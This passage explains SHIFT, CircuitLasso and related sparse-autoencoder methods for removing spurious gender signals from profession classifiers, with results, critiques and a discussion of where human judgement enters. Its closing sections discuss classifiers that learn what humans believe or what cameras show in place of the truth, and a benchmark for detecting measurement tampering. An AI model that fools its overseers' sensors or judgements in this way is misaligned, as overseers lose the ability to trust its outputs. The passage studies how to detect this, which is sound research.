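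Examining a trained classifier may reveal which feature it uses. The two-worlds proof does not rule this out, because it shows only that the labels cannot determine which rule the designer meant.

SHIFT, or Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming, is an attempt to do this for classifiers built from language models. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, describe it as a way to remove unintended signals without labelled conflict inputs. It relies on a tool called a sparse autoencoder. At any point in a language model, the processing of a text takes the form of a long list of numbers, $h$. Single numbers in the list rarely have a clear meaning, so the autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of directions:

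$$h = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon$$

Each direction $v_i$ is an *internal feature*, and $f_i$ is how strongly it is present. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon$ is the remainder. Training makes most of the $f_i$ zero for any given text, which tends to produce internal features that people can interpret, such as one that is active on female pronouns.

SHIFT then measures how much each internal feature contributes to the classifier's success on the training examples. If $m(x)$ is the penalty on example $x$, the effect of an internal feature is the change in the penalty when it is switched off:

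$$\text{effect}_i = m(x \mid \text{do}(f_i = 0)) - m(x)$$

Running the network again for every internal feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate these effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the penalty is to small changes. A person examines the features with the largest effects, looking at the texts on which each is most active and the words it makes more likely, and switches off those that have nothing to do with the task. An optional last step is to retrain the classifier's final layer on the original labelled data.

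### Nurses and professors

The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set consisted only of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The intended feature was profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Marks and colleagues built one classifier from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and found 67 internal features that contributed most to its answers. They judged that 55 of these were irrelevant to profession, mostly because they concerned gender, and switched them off. Accuracy on the test set, in per cent, was:

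| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| **55 random internal features switched off** | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| **55 chosen internal features switched off** | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| **The same, retrained on the original labels** | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| **Trained on labelled data from all four groups** | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column gives the classifier's accuracy when its answers are read as guesses about gender, so a classifier that ignores gender scores about 50 per cent. Together, the two accuracies show how the classifier did on conflict inputs, the female professors and male nurses. The original classifier got the profession right for about 99 per cent of male professors and female nurses, but only about 24 per cent of the conflict inputs. After SHIFT and retraining, it was right for about 95 per cent of the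 first group and 91 per cent of the second.

Retraining on the same ambiguous biographies did not produce a gender classifier again, because most of the information about gender was no longer available to the final layer. Removing that information is like cropping the word out of every HappyFaces picture.

Choosing features by human judgement worked about as well as choosing them with labels. Marks and colleagues used the balanced test set to find the 55 internal features that contributed most to predicting gender. Switching those off gave the same profession accuracy as the human choice, 88.5 per cent, and a lower worst-group accuracy, 62.9 per cent. They also tried the method on individual numbers in the network, but gave up because almost none were interpretable.

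Switching off 43 of 46 internal features in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, raised profession accuracy only from 67.7 to 76.0 per cent. Retraining then raised it to 95.0 per cent, the same as training on all four groups. Some of the removed features had evidently also been useful for recognising professions.

### Was the test too easy?

Critics of the experiment tried a much simpler method than SHIFT. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a classifier on what was left. Using an early layer of Pythia-70M, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy and 89.2 per cent on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. Using the same layer as the original experiment, it reached only 86.5 per cent.

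Ten of the 55 internal features were in the part of the network that first turns words into numbers. Switching off only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent overall and 72.3 per cent on the worst group. Switching off only the other 45 gave 84 per cent overall and 58.5 per cent on the worst group. Most of the improvement could therefore be achieved by switching off features that do little more than recognise particular words.

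The critics concluded that the dataset was too easy to show the method's value, not that the method was bad. One defence of SHIFT is that it requires a person only to recognise an irrelevant internal feature on a list, whereas deleting the pronouns requires knowing beforehand that gender is the problem. This defence is weaker for this dataset, because anyone who looked at a training set of male professors and female nurses would probably suspect gender. A better test would use an incidental feature that nobody had thought of, or one that no particular words reveal.

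Another objection is that the sparse autoencoder was trained on a large, general text collection, and people also used such a collection to interpret its internal features. These collections mention many male nurses and female professors, which are conflict inputs for this task. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretation uses additional unlabelled text, though no additional labels or biographies. On this view, their experiment is closer to the relaxed version of the problem than to the hard one.

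One of SHIFT's inventors replied that the ambiguous biographies alone would probably have been enough for a person to see that an internal feature is active on "she" and "her". The inventor conceded that these biographies could not rule out that the feature is active on female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but called that a strange hypothesis. The reply is reasonable, but every "she" in the ambiguous set is a nurse, so the preference for the simpler description comes from the person, much as the preference for "green" over "grue" does. The pretrained language model also depends on wider text, as with GRASP. It could probably not represent gender and profession separately if it had only ever read about male professors and female nurses.

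### Results from 2026

Later work has made the procedure cheaper. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replace the measurement of effects with a regression, which they call CircuitLasso. It predicts the label $y$ from the strengths $z$ of the internal features at one layer:

$$\hat{A} = \arg\min_A \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

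The last term penalises the total size of the weights $A$, so most of them become zero and a short list of internal features remains. The regression cannot separate gender from profession because both fit the labels, so a person goes through the list to find the features that concern gender.

On the same biographies, profession accuracy in per cent was:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
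|---|---|---|---|
| **Original classifier** | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| **Concept bottleneck** | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
| **SHIFT, retrained** | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| **CircuitLasso, retrained** | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| **Trained on all four groups** | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that uses only how closely a text matches each concept in a list. On the largest model, it was within about two points of the best method, and its worst-group accuracy of 91.5 per cent equalled that of CircuitLasso. Differences this small suggest that the biography task can no longer distinguish good methods from very good ones, which supports the critics. CircuitLasso's advantage in speed is clearer. On the largest model, it took 125 seconds with retraining, compared with 1,056 for SHIFT, not counting the time people spent reading.

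Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the reader. Their test follows an automated version of SHIFT, in which a separate classifier learns to predict gender and the 20 internal features most relevant to it are switched off. The score is the share of the possible improvement that results:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

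$A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy of the original classifier, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy after the change, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy with balanced training data. The best score for professors and nurses was 0.066, and scores for three other pairs of professions ranged from 0.003 to 0.045. By the same formula, the original SHIFT experiment scores about 0.86 before retraining and 1.0 after it.

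These figures come from different set-ups. Marks and colleagues switched off 55 internal features in several parts of the network, while Gadgil and colleagues switched off 20 at a single layer. They suggest that when several autoencoders learn similar internal features, removing 20 can leave copies in place. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about human judgement, but they show that an autoencoder and a list of internal features are not enough by themselves.

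Automation also moves the human decision to an earlier stage, because someone has to choose gender as the feature to remove and provide gender labels. Those labels have to come from biographies in which gender and profession are not perfectly correlated, because if all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, a gender classifier and a profession classifier are trained on identical labels.

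### Where the person comes in

Each method adds something to the labelled data, and each leaves a decision to a person:

| Method | Information added | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| **DivDis and ACE** | Unlabelled conflict inputs and a few labels | The right answer when the heads disagree |
| **DivDis with Grad-CAM** | Unlabelled conflict inputs | Which part of the picture matters |
| **ACE on CoinRun** | Levels without rewards, and one answer | Which image shows success |
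| **SHIFT and CircuitLasso** | Autoencoders trained on general text | Which internal features are irrelevant |
| **Automated SHIFT** | The same autoencoders, and gender labels | That gender is the feature to remove |

If the two HappyFaces designers ran DivDis on the same pictures, they could use the same trained network. The designer of the emotion recogniser would label a smiling face marked SAD as "happy" and keep the face head, while the designer of the text extractor would label it "sad" and keep the word head. Someone studying how biographies describe men and women could likewise start from the 67 internal features in Pythia-70M, keep the ones about gender, and switch off the other 12.

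These methods are therefore also limited by the person's ability to decide which classifier is right. Suppose a language model learns to classify statements as true or false from labels on statements that people can check. "True" and "true according to smart humans" give the same labels on all of these, but different labels on statements that smart people are wrong about. A person asked to label one of those statements would give the mistaken answer, so even if DivDis produced both classifiers, the person's label would select the wrong one.

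Inspecting the classifier's internal features has the same problem. People interpret a feature mainly by looking at the texts on which it is active, and for either of these two features they would see statements that seem true. One of SHIFT's inventors therefore expects the method to fail here, replacing a hard question about the classifier's behaviour with an equally hard one about its internal features.

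One proposed remedy is to interpret an internal feature by what it is computed from and what it affects, as well as by the texts that activate it. Another is to focus on cases where the wrong classifier has to compute something easy to notice. For example, a classifier that predicts whether a vault looks safe on camera always has to process information about the cameras, while one that predicts whether the vault is safe does not have to. A person who finds that a classifier's answer always depends on the cameras has reason to suspect it, even without knowing whether the vault is safe.

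Measurement tampering detection is a benchmark for problems of this kind, in which a model has to notice when sensor readings no longer reflect what happened. Daniels and colleagues report that ACE, without using the readings that might be false, did about as well on it as other methods. They describe the result as early.
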